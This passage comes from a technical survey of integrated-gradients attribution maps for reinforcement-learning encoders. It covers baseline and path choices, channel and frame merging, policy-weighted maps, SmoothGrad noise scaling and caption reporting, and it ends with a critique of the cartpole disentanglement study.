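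The attributions now depend on the choice of $D$, as they did before on the choice of baseline. In frames from a trained cartpole agent the pole is mostly upright, whereas early in training it mostly hangs down. For a frame with an upright pole, an angle unit's total attribution would be near zero if $D$ came from the trained agent and large if it came from early training. For frame stacks, $D$ should contain whole stacks, so that the reference motion is real.

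Sturmfels and colleagues found that with 500 samples the sum converged more slowly than for ordinary IG. Sampling error in the reference average adds further error. If a unit's output has a standard deviation of 0.5 across frames, its average over 100 frames is typically off by 0.05. To check the calculation without this sampling error, one can compare the sum with the unit's average over the frames actually drawn.

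Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with IG on 18 benchmark scores for synthetic data with correlated features, using 900 samples for training and 100 for testing. Expected gradients did better on 17 of the 18, but mostly by small margins, such as 3.731 against 3.667. The benchmarks mask features with means, resampled values or imputed values, which resemble the way expected gradients represents a missing feature.

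In *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) restrict baselines to images that the network treats like the input. They motivate this with a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are larger. At (1.5, 1.5), IG from a zero baseline assigns 2.5 to $x_1$ and 3.5 to $x_2$, so $x_2$ appears more important even though $x_1$ has three times the weight of $x_2$ there. A baseline from the same region restores the ratio of 3 to 1. To find such baselines, they cluster the network's outputs on the training images and draw from the input's cluster.

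The test used 50,000 photographs, with 20 gradients per image for each path method. The scores measure how the classifier's output changes as pixels are inserted or deleted in order of attribution.

| Method | VGG-16, insertion (higher is better) | VGG-16, deletion (lower is better) | ResNet-34, insertion | ResNet-34, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.227 | 0.227 | 0.355 | 0.356 |
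| Plain gradient | 0.418 | 0.204 | 0.487 | 0.175 |
| IG, zero baseline | 0.425 | 0.222 | 0.489 | 0.425 |
| Expected gradients | 0.443 | 0.180 | 0.526 | 0.259 |
| Local path integration | 0.487 | 0.175 | 0.547 | 0.257 |

Local references beat references from the whole training set in every column, though only slightly in the last. The plain gradient has the best deletion score on ResNet-34, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of a consistent advantage. Also, 20 steps is the bare minimum for integrated gradients.

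The idea is less promising for an encoder unit. Frames with similar encoder outputs have similar values for each unit, so the difference that integrated gradients divides among the pixels is close to zero. If the cart is in the same place in all of these frames, the map doesn't show the effect of its position.

### A maximum-entropy image

Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, defines absence by the network's own output. The baseline is the image for which a classifier's probabilities are most evenly spread, found by gradient ascent on their entropy:

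$$x' = \arg\max_x\, H\bigl(\mathrm{softmax}(f(x))\bigr).$$

One such image serves as the baseline for every input. Tan tested the idea on synthetic tabular data in which only known columns determined the label. The uniform baselines whose attributions were most accurate were near the entropy maximum. The pattern was similar but looser on handwritten digits, where a vote among other attribution methods stood in for the correct answer. Gaussian noise did better in one of the additional experiments.

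The maximum-entropy baseline does not transfer to encoder units, because their fifty tanh values are not probabilities and applying a softmax to them would give a meaningless entropy. It could be used to attribute an action to pixels when the policy head chooses among a few discrete actions. For continuous actions drawn from a normal distribution, the entropy depends only on the spread, so a frame can have maximum entropy even when the mean action is a hard push to the left.

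### A generated neutral image

A generative model can produce a version of the image that lacks one thing, such as a disease. Geiger and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, which compresses images into a short code and rebuilds them. They adjusted the code of a diseased scan until a classifier called the rebuilt image normal, then used that image as the baseline. They did this because some diseases appear as a missing signal. In manometry, which records pressure in the gullet during swallowing, several disorders show weak or absent pressure, so a baseline of zeros resembles the disease.

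The score measures how well the maps overlapped with regions marked as diseased in 80 manometry recordings, 263 chest X-rays and 277 brain scans. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Ones | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Blurred | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Uniform noise | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Expected gradients, 50 training images | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
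| Generated normal image | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Average over 50 generated images | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

The gain is clear where disease appears as something missing from the image. It nearly disappears for brain tumours, which are mostly bright. A plain white baseline did better on the X-rays, where the generator often failed to produce a convincing image. The test also favours generated baselines. If the generator changes only the diseased region, attribution can fall only there, whatever the classifier relies on. Geiger and colleagues count this focus as an advantage, but it means the overlap partly measures what the generator changes.

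A robot scene has no healthy state, so someone would have to choose what the generator removes, perhaps an obstacle. The generator also redraws everything else slightly wrong. If $\tilde x$ is the plain reconstruction of the frame and $x'$ the edited one, the total splits into

$$z_j(x) - z_j(x') = \bigl[z_j(x) - z_j(\tilde x)\bigr] + \bigl[z_j(\tilde x) - z_j(x')\bigr].$$

The first bracketed term is the unit's response to the generator's reconstruction errors. Computing it takes one extra run of the encoder. If it is large, the map mostly reflects these errors.

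### Comparisons on tables of numbers

Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, tested six kinds of baseline with four attribution methods, including IG, on five tabular datasets, on subjects such as spam and card fraud. They replaced the highest-ranked columns with noise and measured how far the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell. No baseline was best everywhere. Constant, blurred, Gaussian and data-average baselines were competitive, while uniform noise and maximum distance often did little or no better than a random comparison. Sturmfels and colleagues had found uniform noise among the best baselines in a similar test on photographs. Haug and colleagues suspect that uniform noise produces table rows unlike any real data.

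Their result has little relevance to pixels, but it does apply to finding which units change the action, because the policy head receives 50 or 56 numbers, much like a row of a table. Uniform noise between −1 and 1 would combine unit values that never occur together, so vectors recorded from real frames are the safer reference.

In *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024) trained a network to pick out simulated collisions that produce a hypothetical heavy quark among ten kinds of ordinary collision. They computed IG for 5,000 of these heavy-quark collisions, once with a zero vector as the baseline and once averaged over 200 ordinary collisions as baselines. They then retrained the network on only the top-ranked features. The averaged baselines gave higher accuracy until about 15 features were used, and performance levelled off at around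 12. Retraining shows which features are informative in the data, which may differ from the features the original network used.

Their reasons apply here more than their numbers do. They object to a zero baseline because zero is a specific direction when the input is an angle, just as it is a specific position for a cart. They also drew their references from the class they wanted to contrast against. For a unit that may detect a grasped object, the equivalent references would be frames in which the gripper is empty.

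### Rendering the baseline in a simulator

A simulator can supply that contrast exactly. Let $R(s, c)$ be the frame it renders when one property, such as pole length, has the value $c$ and everything else about the scene is $s$. Take $x = R(s, c)$ as the image and $x' = R(s, c')$ as the baseline. Completeness then gives

$$\sum_i A_{ij} = z_j\bigl(R(s, c)\bigr) - z_j\bigl(R(s, c')\bigr).$$

The right-hand side is the unit's response to an intervention that changes $c'$ into $c$ and keeps the rest fixed. The attributions divide only that response. Both ends of the line are ordinary, fully lit frames, so the steep rise that layer normalisation can cause near black does not occur.

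This is a proposal, not an established practice. The closest published methods use generated images. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021) computes IG between a real image and a generated counterpart from another class. According to *IG2*, such a counterpart should be realistic and closely related to the original. A simulator with full control of the scene meets both conditions without any training.

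Suppose a unit in the coloured cartpole has these values for four renderings of the same moment.

| | Blue pole | Green pole |
|---|---|---|
| Long pole | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Short pole | −0.2 | −0.1 |

For the frame with the long blue pole, the attributions total 0.8 against a baseline with a short blue pole and 0.1 against one with a long green pole. Both maps mark the pole, but the totals show that this unit responds mainly to length. The effect of length also depends on colour, since lengthening a green pole changes the unit by only 0.6.

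The IG attributions for a unit sum to the difference between its activations on the input and on the baseline. Two runs of the encoder give this total without gradients, so IG adds only the location of the pixels responsible, and even that is incomplete. For example, if the baseline is the same scene with a shorter pole, the pixels at the pole's base are identical in both images, so they get zero attribution even if the unit compares the tip with the base. Shadows that move with the pole also count as part of the change.

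Moving an object is harder, because halfway along the straight line the frame contains two half-transparent carts and no cart in between. The simulator can avoid this by rendering a series of frames $x^0, x^1, \dots, x^K$ in which the cart moves a little each time. Applying IG to each neighbouring pair and adding up the maps preserves the total, because the intermediate values cancel:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[z_j(x^k) - z_j(x^{k-1})\bigr] = z_j(x^K) - z_j(x^0).$$

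A pixel that the cart passes over and leaves again can then receive attribution, although it looks the same at both ends.

A related baseline for motion, which also works on a real robot, repeats the newest frame three times to show the same scene at rest. The attributions then sum to the difference between the unit's response to the real stack and its response to this static one. They all fall on the two older frames, because the newest frame is the same in both stacks.

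### Changing the path

The rendered series changes both the baseline and the path. The total attribution depends on the baseline but not on the path between the two images, which only affects how that total is divided among the pixels.

Guided IG changes only the path, moving the pixels with the smallest gradients first. Blur IG also changes the baseline, because its path runs from a heavily blurred image to the sharp one. Geodesic methods search for a shortest path under a distance measure, which may come from the network's sensitivity or from a generative model. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* applies singular value decomposition to the difference between baseline and image and adds the largest components first, so broad structure tends to appear before texture. It varied both the path and the baseline in a test on 500 photographs with a ResNet-18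 classifier. Higher scores in this test mean that the pixel ranking better predicted the effect of inserting and deleting pixels.

| Path | Zero baseline | Mean colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

With a zero baseline, the spectral path more than doubles the straight line's score. With a blurred copy of the input as the baseline, it adds only 0.01, and Guided IG scores lower than the straight line. Much of the benefit of a better path may therefore come from compensating for a poor baseline. In the main comparison on the same network, paths through the latent space of a generative model scored about the same as the straight line (0.160 against 0.159).

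Some recent methods change both. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) starts at the image and changes it until the classifier's probabilities are nearly even, then uses the result as the baseline. Like Tan's baseline, this needs class probabilities. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) samples baselines along the path, and *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) integrates a network's expected response to a distribution of images rather than to one image at a time. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) instead changes the weights on the gradients.

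On a curved path, attributions are guaranteed to sum to the change in output (completeness) only if each gradient is multiplied by the path's step at that point. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (Sobieski and Biecek, 2024) describes Latent Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients over images along a path through a generative model and multiplies the average by $x_i - x'_i$. This multiplication guarantees completeness only for a straight path, so the method's attributions may not sum to the change in output when the path is curved.

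For an encoder with 50 units, Guided IG must compute a separate path for each unit. The spectral path depends only on the frame and the baseline, so all 50 units can share the same blends and forward passes.

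## From pixel attributions to an overlaid heat map

For a stack of three colour frames and an encoder with 50 units, integrated gradients gives 50 × 63,504 = 3,175,200 attributions, but a greyscale map of 84 by 84 pixels holds only 7,056 values. To make the map, researchers merge colour channels, frames and sometimes units, then rescale the result and lay it over a frame. Different choices in these steps can turn the same attributions into very different pictures.

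### Merging colours and frames

Each pixel has separate attributions for red, green and blue, but the heat map has only one value per pixel. Adding the three attributions preserves completeness, because the map still sums to the change in the unit's value. However, attributions of opposite sign cancel. Suppose a unit computes red minus blue, and a magenta pixel has a value of 0.4 for each. With a black baseline, red gets an attribution of +0.4 and blue gets −0.4, so they sum to 0, while their absolute values sum to 0.8. The table compares this pixel with another whose attributions are all positive.

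| Rule for merging | Attributions +0.4, 0, −0.4 | Attributions +0.2, +0.1, +0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 0.4 |
| Sum of absolute values | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Largest absolute value | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Square root of the summed squares | 0.57 | 0.24 |

The magenta pixel is dimmer than the other pixel under the plain sum and brighter under every other rule. Both results are defensible. Darkening the magenta pixel to black leaves the unit's output unchanged, which matches the sum of 0. Repainting it pure red raises the output from 0 to 0.4, which only the other rules reflect. A summed map can therefore show nothing for a unit that compares colours wherever the scene is grey or white, while a map of absolute values shows the grey floor as bright.

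The phrase "absolute attributions" is ambiguous because one can take absolute values before or after summing the channels. For the magenta pixel, taking them before summing gives 0.8, while taking them after gives 0.

Merging the frames of a stack raises the same problem, with motion in place of colour. Consider a unit that measures horizontal movement by multiplying each pixel's change in brightness between two frames by the pixel's horizontal coordinate (1, 2 or 3) and adding up the results. A pole with brightness 0.8 moves from the middle position to the right one, across a floor with brightness 0.2. From a black baseline the attributions are:

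| Position | Newer frame | Older frame | Sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left (floor in both frames) | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Middle (pole in the older frame) | 0.4 | −1.6 | −1.2 | 2.0 |
| Right (pole in the newer frame) | 2.4 | −0.6 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

With signed sums, the motionless floor gets zero, the pole's old and new positions get opposite signs, and the total of 0.6 equals the unit's value. With absolute values, the floor is highlighted even though nothing moved there. Both versions highlight the middle position, where the newer frame shows only bare floor, so someone who sees the map over that frame may conclude that the unit responds to the floor. Drawing each frame's attributions over that frame avoids this.

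Dunion and colleagues compare the maps of two encoders that take different numbers of frames. The encoder from SVEA, the reinforcement learning algorithm that they extend, takes three stacked frames, while the encoder trained with their own method takes one. Each position therefore combines up to nine values in a map for the SVEA encoder and three in a map for the other. Dunion and colleagues do not specify how they merged the values for either encoder. If they added absolute values over the frames, a moving pole would leave a wider mark on the SVEA maps even if both encoders responded to the same part of it.

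### One absolute map for each unit

The simpler of the two published recipes makes a separate heat map for each unit. Dunion and colleagues use Captum to compute attributions for each of the 56 units from a black baseline, then overlay the absolute values on the frame. They show the maps in order of each unit's summed attributions, from "most active to least active".

Absolute values are suitable for comparing encoders because the sign of a tanh unit is arbitrary. But they hide whether a region raised or lowered the unit's activation, and the map no longer sums to the change in activation from the baseline.

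The order of the maps depends on whether the attributions are summed before or after the absolute value is taken, which the description leaves open. If they are summed before, each total is the unit's value on the frame minus its value on black. A unit that falls from 0.7 on black to 0.4 on the frame has a total of −0.3 and ranks below one that rises by 0.01. Reversing the unit's sign, which changes nothing about the policy, would move it towards the top. If they are summed after, the order no longer depends on signs, but large positive and negative attributions add up instead of cancelling, so a unit can rank first even if its value is the same on the frame as on black.

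Both orders apply to a single frame, and neither takes the policy into account. Suppose one component of the action is $a = 10z_1 + z_2$, and that from the black baseline to the frame $z_1$ changes by 0.1 and $z_2$ by 1, so each contributes 1 to the change in $a$. If no attributions cancel, the map of $z_1$ totals 0.1 and that of $z_2$ totals 1, so $z_1$ ranks lower even though it contributes just as much to the action.

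### Weighting the maps by the policy

The recipe of Dunion and Albrecht brings in the policy and produces one map per camera instead of one per unit. Let $A_{ij}$ again be the attribution of unit $j$ to pixel value $i$, and let $w_j$ be the attribution of the policy's output to unit $j$. The map is

$$M_i = \sum_j \lvert w_j A_{ij}\rvert ,$$

which they rescale to run from 0 to 1 for each camera.

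The "policy's output" needs a definition, because a policy head usually returns several numbers. In the *DrQ* code by Yarats and colleagues, on which both recipes build, the head returns a mean and a spread for every component of the action, so the six-jointed cheetah has 12 outputs. The agent samples actions from this distribution during training, but uses the mean when set to act deterministically. A map of the mean shows what moves the joint, while a map of the spread shows what makes the policy more or less random, so adding the two mixes different questions. Adding the means of several joints lets an increase in one cancel a decrease in another.

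The weighting itself has a flaw, which the example above exposes. Let $\Delta_j = z_j(x) - z_j(x')$ be the change in unit $j$ between the baseline and the image. Suppose the calculation for the policy head runs along the straight line from the vector $z(x')$ to the vector $z(x)$, and let $G_j$ be the average slope of the action with respect to unit $j$ on that line. Then $w_j = G_j\Delta_j$, which is the unit's contribution to the action. By completeness the pixel attributions of the unit sum to $\Delta_j$, so

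$$\sum_i w_j A_{ij} = w_j\Delta_j = G_j\Delta_j^2 .$$

The unit's change enters twice, once through the weight and once through the pixels.

| | $z_1$ | $z_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average slope of the action | 10 | 1 |
| Change in the unit | 0.1 | 1 |
| Contribution to the action | 1 | 1 |
| Total of the weighted pixel attributions | 0.1 | 1 |
| The same total divided by the unit's change | 1 | 1 |

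On the map, the pixels behind $z_2$ have ten times the total brightness of those behind the other unit, although the two units contribute equally. Training can produce such a case by giving a unit a narrow range and the policy head a large weight for it.

Squaring the change also removes its sign. If $z_2$ had fallen by 1, it would have contributed −1 to the action, but its weighted attributions would still sum to +1. Dropping the absolute values from the recipe would therefore not produce a correct signed map.

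Dividing by the unit's change repairs both problems. The weight becomes $w_j/\Delta_j = G_j$, and the map

$$R_i = \sum_j G_j A_{ij}$$

sums to $\sum_j w_j$, the whole change in the action. The division fails when $\Delta_j$ is zero and magnifies numerical errors when it is close to zero. It is easier to skip it, since IG computes the average slope $G_j$ anyway before multiplying by the change. For a unit with no net change, the original recipe gives a weight of zero and erases the map. The repaired version keeps its positive and negative attributions, which cancel in the total but may lie on different parts of the scene.

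All of this assumes that the calculation for the policy head starts from the encoder's output on the black image. Captum's default baseline is a vector of zeros, which the encoder does not generally output for a black image. With that default, the weight would be $G_j z_j(x)$, with the slope averaged along the line from zero to the encoder's output. Suppose a cart-position unit rises from −0.8 on the black image to 0 when the cart is at the middle of the rail, and the action has a slope of 10 with respect to that unit. The unit's weight is 0, although its change from the black image moved the action by 8. Using slopes as weights also removes this zero, but the map sums to the change in the action only if both calculations use matching baselines.

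### Conductance and direct attribution

Conductance, which Kedar Dhamdhere, Mukund Sundararajan and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2018, multiplies the two slopes at every blend before averaging, so it doesn't count a unit's change twice. In the example, both units have a conductance of 1.

Captum's *API Reference* lists Neuron Integrated Gradients, Neuron Conductance and Layer Conductance, which are easy to mix up. Neuron Integrated Gradients returns $A_{ij}$, the map of a unit without reference to the action. Neuron Conductance returns the part of the action's attribution that flows from each pixel value through one unit. Layer Conductance sums these parts over the pixels, giving one number per unit.

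Even the repaired map can differ from conductance, since the product of two averages is not the average of a product. Take a single unit with two pixel values,

$$z = \min(x_1, 0.5) + \max(x_2 - 0.5,\, 0), \qquad a = 2\max(z - 0.5,\, 0),$$

and an image at (1, 1) with a black baseline. On the first half of the line only $x_1$ moves the unit, from 0 to 0.5, and the action stays at zero. On the second half only $x_2$ moves the unit, from 0.5 to 1, and the action rises to 1. Each pixel value receives 0.5 of the unit's change, so the repaired map divides the action equally. Conductance gives 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, because the action changed only while $x_2$ was moving the unit.

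In the full image, setting either pixel to zero lowers the unit to 0.5 and the action to 0. The equal division is closer to this result than conductance is, so conductance isn't necessarily the better guide to what the policy depends on, even though it follows the straight-line path exactly.

To find only which pixels affect the action, one can treat the encoder and policy head as a single function and attribute $a$ directly to the pixels, without unit maps or weights. The resulting map correctly omits effects that cancel between units. It does not show which unit carries an effect, but neither does the map of Dunion and Albrecht, because they also sum over units. The direct map is therefore a natural check on theirs.

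### Weighting without a policy

Crabbé and van der Schaar weight the unit maps by the units' own values, so that they can explain an encoder that has no labels or policy attached. They start from the inner product between the vector for the image $x$, which stays fixed, and the vector for any other image $\tilde x$:

$$g(\tilde x) = \sum_j z_j(x)\,z_j(\tilde x).$$

This is a single number, so any attribution method can explain it. With a linear method such as integrated gradients, the attribution of pixel value $i$ is

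$$b_i = \sum_j z_j(x)\,A_{ij},$$

and these attributions sum to $\sum_j z_j(x)\,[z_j(x) - z_j(x')]$. The code has to hold the weights $z_j(x)$ constant while it computes gradients, otherwise it explains the squared length of the vector instead.

A plain sum over units would depend on the arbitrary signs of tanh units. The weights remove this dependence without absolute values, because flipping a unit's sign flips both its weight and its attribution, which leaves $b_i$ unchanged. But a unit with a value of zero gets no weight, so the cart-position unit contributes nothing to $b_i$ when the cart is at the position that the unit happens to encode as zero.

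Changing the weight to $z_j(x) - z_j(x')$ would suit tanh units better. Each unit would then count according to how far it moved from its baseline value, and the attributions would sum to the squared distance between $z(x)$ and $z(x')$. This weighting, too, squares each unit's change, which is correct for a map that divides up a squared distance but distorts the contributions to the action in the policy-weighted map.

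The options also differ in how much computation they need. The table shows the number of backward passes through the encoder for 56 units and 50 points on the line. These passes take far more computation than passes through a small policy head.

| Map | Sum over the pixels | Backward passes through the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute map for every unit | No fixed value | 2,800 |
| Policy-weighted map with absolute values | No fixed value | 2,800 |
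| Repaired policy-weighted map, signed | Change in the action | 50 |
| Conductance map for every unit | The unit's share of the change in the action | 2,800 |
| Direct map from pixels to action | Change in the action | 50 |
| Label-free map, signed | Change in the inner product | 50 |

A map needs only 50 passes if it explains a single number. Using absolute values takes more passes, because each unit's map must be computed before its signs can be removed.

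### SmoothGrad-Squared and the size of the noise

Attribution maps often look speckled, and Dunion and Albrecht treat theirs with SmoothGrad-Squared. This step adds random noise to the image $n$ times, computes the attributions of each noisy copy and averages their squares:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} A_{ij}\bigl(x + \epsilon^{(k)}\bigr)^2 ,$$

where each $\epsilon^{(k)}$ is an image of Gaussian noise. A benchmark that retrained classifiers after deleting the highest-ranked pixels favoured this squared version.

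Squaring removes the signs of the attributions before the channels are merged, so opposite attributions to red and blue no longer cancel. It also exaggerates contrast. A pixel with half the attribution of another gets a quarter of its brightness, and an attribution of 1 spread evenly over 100 pixels has squares that sum to only 0.01. Large regions of weakly attributed pixels therefore look dim next to small regions of strongly attributed ones. Taking the square root at the end restores the original units, but not the signs.

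The name "smoothing" is also slightly misleading. Captum's *NoiseTunnel* can return the mean of the attributions, the mean of their squares or their variance. The mean square equals the square of the mean plus the variance. A pixel whose attribution is 0.2 for every noisy copy has a mean square of 0.04, while one that alternates between +0.4 and −0.4 averages zero but has a mean square of 0.16. A bright pixel on the squared map may therefore have a steady effect on the unit, or an effect that changes sign with tiny disturbances. Printing the variance map next to the squared map would distinguish these cases without computing more gradients.

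By default, Captum draws five noisy copies of the input, with a standard deviation of 1.0, and returns the plain mean of their attributions unless the user requests squaring. It doesn't clip the noisy copies to valid pixel values. If pixels range from 0 to 255, the standard deviation is only 0.4% of the range, and the noise is too small to see. If they range from 0 to 1, the standard deviation equals the full range, and 62% to 66% of the noisy values fall outside it, depending on the original brightness.

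The two scales produce different kinds of map. Take a unit that is a weighted sum, with a black baseline that receives no noise. The attribution of pixel value $i$ on a noisy copy is $w_i(x_i + \epsilon_i)$, where $w_i$ is now the pixel's weight in the unit. For noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, its expected square is

$$w_i^2\,(x_i^2 + \sigma^2).$$

The table gives this value for two pixels with the same weight, setting the squared attribution of a white pixel without noise to 1.

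| Pixel scale | White pixel | Black pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 1.00 | 0.000015 |
| 0 to 1 | 2 | 1 |

On the larger scale, the noise has almost no effect in this case, and black pixels stay invisible. On the smaller scale, the noise moves black pixels away from the baseline, so they become visible, and the map comes close to showing squared weights regardless of the image. This could be useful, but five samples are far too few. The estimate for a single pixel value would typically be off by 63% for black and 55% for white, which adds more speckle than most unsmoothed maps contain.

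The code behind these papers suggests that the frames were on a scale from 0 to 255. The *DrQ* encoder, by Yarats and colleagues, divides its input by 255, so it expects unscaled images. The 2023 paper's code, *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentanglement* by uoe-agents, builds on *DrQ*. If Dunion and Albrecht passed ordinary frames to an encoder of this type and kept Captum's defaults, their noise was one grey level, and the step did little more than square the attributions. This is an inference from how the encoder works, and a plotting script could have scaled the frames or set the noise explicitly.

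The default noise also causes a problem for encoders that divide by 255 only when some value exceeds 1. It pushes some values of a frame scaled from 0 to 1 above 1, so the encoder divides the whole batch by 255 and processes images that are almost black. Setting the noise as a fraction of the pixel range avoids all these problems. Noise of 10% means a standard deviation of 25.5 on the 0 to 255 scale and 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale.

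In the policy-weighted recipe, squaring can also make the double counting worse. Suppose $z_1$ and $z_2$ in the earlier example each depend on a single pixel, and the squaring comes before the weighting. The squared attributions are 0.01 and 1, and both weights are 1, so two pixels that contribute equally to the action now differ by a factor of 100 on the map.

The completeness gap cannot verify the squared map, because the squared attributions have no correct total to compare with. Captum can still return the gap with the map, but it computes the gap from the ordinary attributions of the noisy copies. Using five copies also raises the number of backward passes per frame from 2,800 to 14,000 for 56 units.

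### Rescaling and overlay

To turn attributions into brightness, software commonly rescales each map to the range from 0 to 1:

$$\tilde M_i = \frac{M_i - \min M}{\max M - \min M}.$$

Dividing a map by its largest value discards the size of the attributions. A unit that changed by 0.001 can produce a map as vivid as that of a unit that changed by 1, even though the first map may be mostly numerical error. Dunion and Albrecht rescale each camera's map separately, which makes the pattern within each view visible but means that brightness can't be compared between views. If the largest value is 2 on one camera's map and 0.02 on the other's, both become 1.

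A single extreme pixel can also darken the rest of the map. If its value is ten times the next largest, scaling by the maximum leaves every other pixel at 0.1 or below. Dividing by a high percentile instead and clipping the results at 1 makes the other pixels easier to see, but pixels at full brightness may then differ widely in attribution.

Min-max normalization is a poor choice for signed maps because it moves zero. If attributions range from −0.1 to 0.3, a pixel with no attribution maps to 0.25, and if they range from −0.3 to 0.1, it maps to 0.75. Dividing by the largest absolute value keeps zero at zero, so white can mean no attribution on every map, with red for positive values and blue for negative ones.

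The overlay blends the attribution map with the frame. If both are grey and each has half the weight, a floor pixel with brightness 0.8 and no attribution appears at 0.4, the same as a black pixel with a rescaled attribution of 0.8. With a black baseline, each attribution is already multiplied by the pixel's brightness, and the overlay adds that brightness again. A coloured map over a faint grey frame reduces the confusion, and printing the map separately beside the frame removes it. Dunion and colleagues print the raw frame next to their overlays, which at least lets readers see which bright areas were already in the frame.

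The method used to enlarge the picture for print also matters when the pole is only a few pixels wide. Smooth interpolation spreads each pixel's brightness over its neighbours, so a mark on the pole's edge can appear to cover the floor beside it. Repeating each pixel as a square block looks cruder but keeps each attribution within its original pixel.

### What a caption has to state

A reader can interpret a map only with enough information to work back from its colours to the attributions. For a single unit, a complete caption could look like this:

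> This heat map shows integrated gradients for unit 17 of the policy's encoder, after tanh, computed from a black image with 50 Gauss-Legendre points. The unit was chosen for having the largest absolute change from black. Its value is 0.41 on this frame stack and 0.20 on black. The attributions over all three frames sum to 0.209, and their absolute values sum to 1.3. The map shows only the newest frame, with the colour channels summed with their signs. Red raises the unit's value and blue lowers it. Full colour means ±0.01 on all 50 maps, which are not smoothed or clipped.

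Most of these details take only a few words to report, and several change the meaning of the picture. The two values and the two sums show that the attributions mostly cancel, which a colour scale can't show. The shared colour scale lets the reader compare units, and the reason for choosing unit 17 shows whether the map is typical or striking.

For a smoothed map, the caption should also give the number of noisy copies, the standard deviation of the noise and the pixel scale, and say whether the values are means or squares. For a map that combines units, it should give the formula for the weights and the baseline used for the policy head, and say which action component the map explains and whether it explains the mean or the spread.

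## What these maps have been used to show about control policies

Two studies have applied integrated gradients to encoder units in some detail. Dunion and colleagues used the method in cartpole to argue that single units carry single properties of the scene. Dunion and Albrecht used it on robot arms to compare two parts of an encoder. Both studies also measured how well the policies performed, so readers can compare the maps with the performance results. Few studies quantify the maps themselves. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes saliency maps as a mainly exploratory tool in this field and cites only two earlier studies that analysed them quantitatively.

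### Pole length in the cartpole study

In Dunion and colleagues' coloured cartpole task, the simulator picks a pole length and colour at the start of each episode, and the two match with probability 0.95. After training, the researchers reverse the odds, so the rare combinations become common.

They compare agents trained with SVEA, an algorithm that trains the critic on both ordinary and artificially altered images, with agents that also use their own training objective, Conditional Mutual Information for Disentanglement (CMID). Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Many earlier methods push it towards zero between units, but this cannot separate correlated properties such as length and colour. CMID penalises only the mutual information that remains after accounting for the unit's previous value and the agent's previous action.

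The algorithm does this by shuffling. For unit 17, for example, it finds the five moments in the training batch when the unit's previous value and the agent's previous action were most similar to the current ones. It then combines unit 17's current value with the other 55 units' values from one of those moments. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell these mixed vectors from real ones, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. If the discriminator can do no better than chance, the other units contain no information about unit 17 beyond what its previous value and the agent's previous action already provide.

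A length unit can meet this condition even though length and colour are correlated. The pole's length stays fixed within an episode, so the unit's previous value already determines its current one, and a colour unit adds no information. But the pole's colour stays fixed too, so a noiseless unit that mixes length and colour would also meet the condition. The objective alone therefore does not guarantee separate units.

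Dunion and colleagues computed maps for all 56 units of one trained encoder of each kind, using a single frame, to see what the units encode. They conclude that SVEA mixes many image properties in one unit, while the encoder trained with CMID has units that each encode only one property, such as pole length. They did not score these 112 maps or show maps from the other training runs.

A map that highlights only the pole cannot show whether a unit encodes the pole's length, its colour, or its angle, which an agent needs to swing the pole up. The black baseline can also hide a unit's dependence on colour. The maps support only the narrower claim that, on this frame, some units of the CMID encoder responded mostly to the pole, while the SVEA units drew on more of the image.

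The correlation is also why the researchers used pictures instead of disentanglement scores. If 95% of the poles of one length are blue, a unit that encodes only colour also predicts length well, and a score based on finding one unit per property could rate a perfectly separated encoder as mixed. Agents Lab adds that the field has no common definition of disentanglement for correlated properties and no measure of it. This obstacle is easier to avoid in a simulator. Dunion and colleagues also built a test version in which colour and length are independent, so its frames would meet the scores' assumption of independence.

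The evidence from the agents' behaviour is much stronger. The table gives the mean return (total reward per episode) over ten episodes for each of five training runs, with its standard error. Neither agent was trained further before these tests.

| Cartpole test | SVEA | SVEA with CMID |
|---|---|---|
| Colour odds reversed | 233.1 ± 25.3 | 746.0 ± 77.8 |
| Colour independent of length | 371.5 ± 21.0 | 878.8 ± 12.4 |
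| 216 unseen colours, average | 220.2 ± 27.4 | 692.2 ± 166.3 |
| 216 unseen colours, worst | 165.8 ± 13.8 | 379.1 ± 70.1 |
| 216 unseen colours, best | 588.7 ± 87.2 | 834.1 ± 105.8 |

Part of the gap comes from better learning in general, since CMID also raised returns during training, before any colours changed. Conditioning also seems to matter, because a variant that minimised ordinary mutual information did worse before and after the reversal. CMID raised the return right after the colour change by 77% on average across four tasks, which also included a walker, a hopper and a finger that spins an object.

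These numbers are good evidence that the CMID agent copes better with changes of colour, but they do not show that length has its own unit. An encoder that ignored colour, or a policy head that gave the colour units little weight, would produce the same returns. The agent's returns also differ between its best and worst unseen colours, so it may still depend somewhat on colour, although picking the extremes of 216 noisy averages exaggerates that difference.

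### Shared and private features from several cameras

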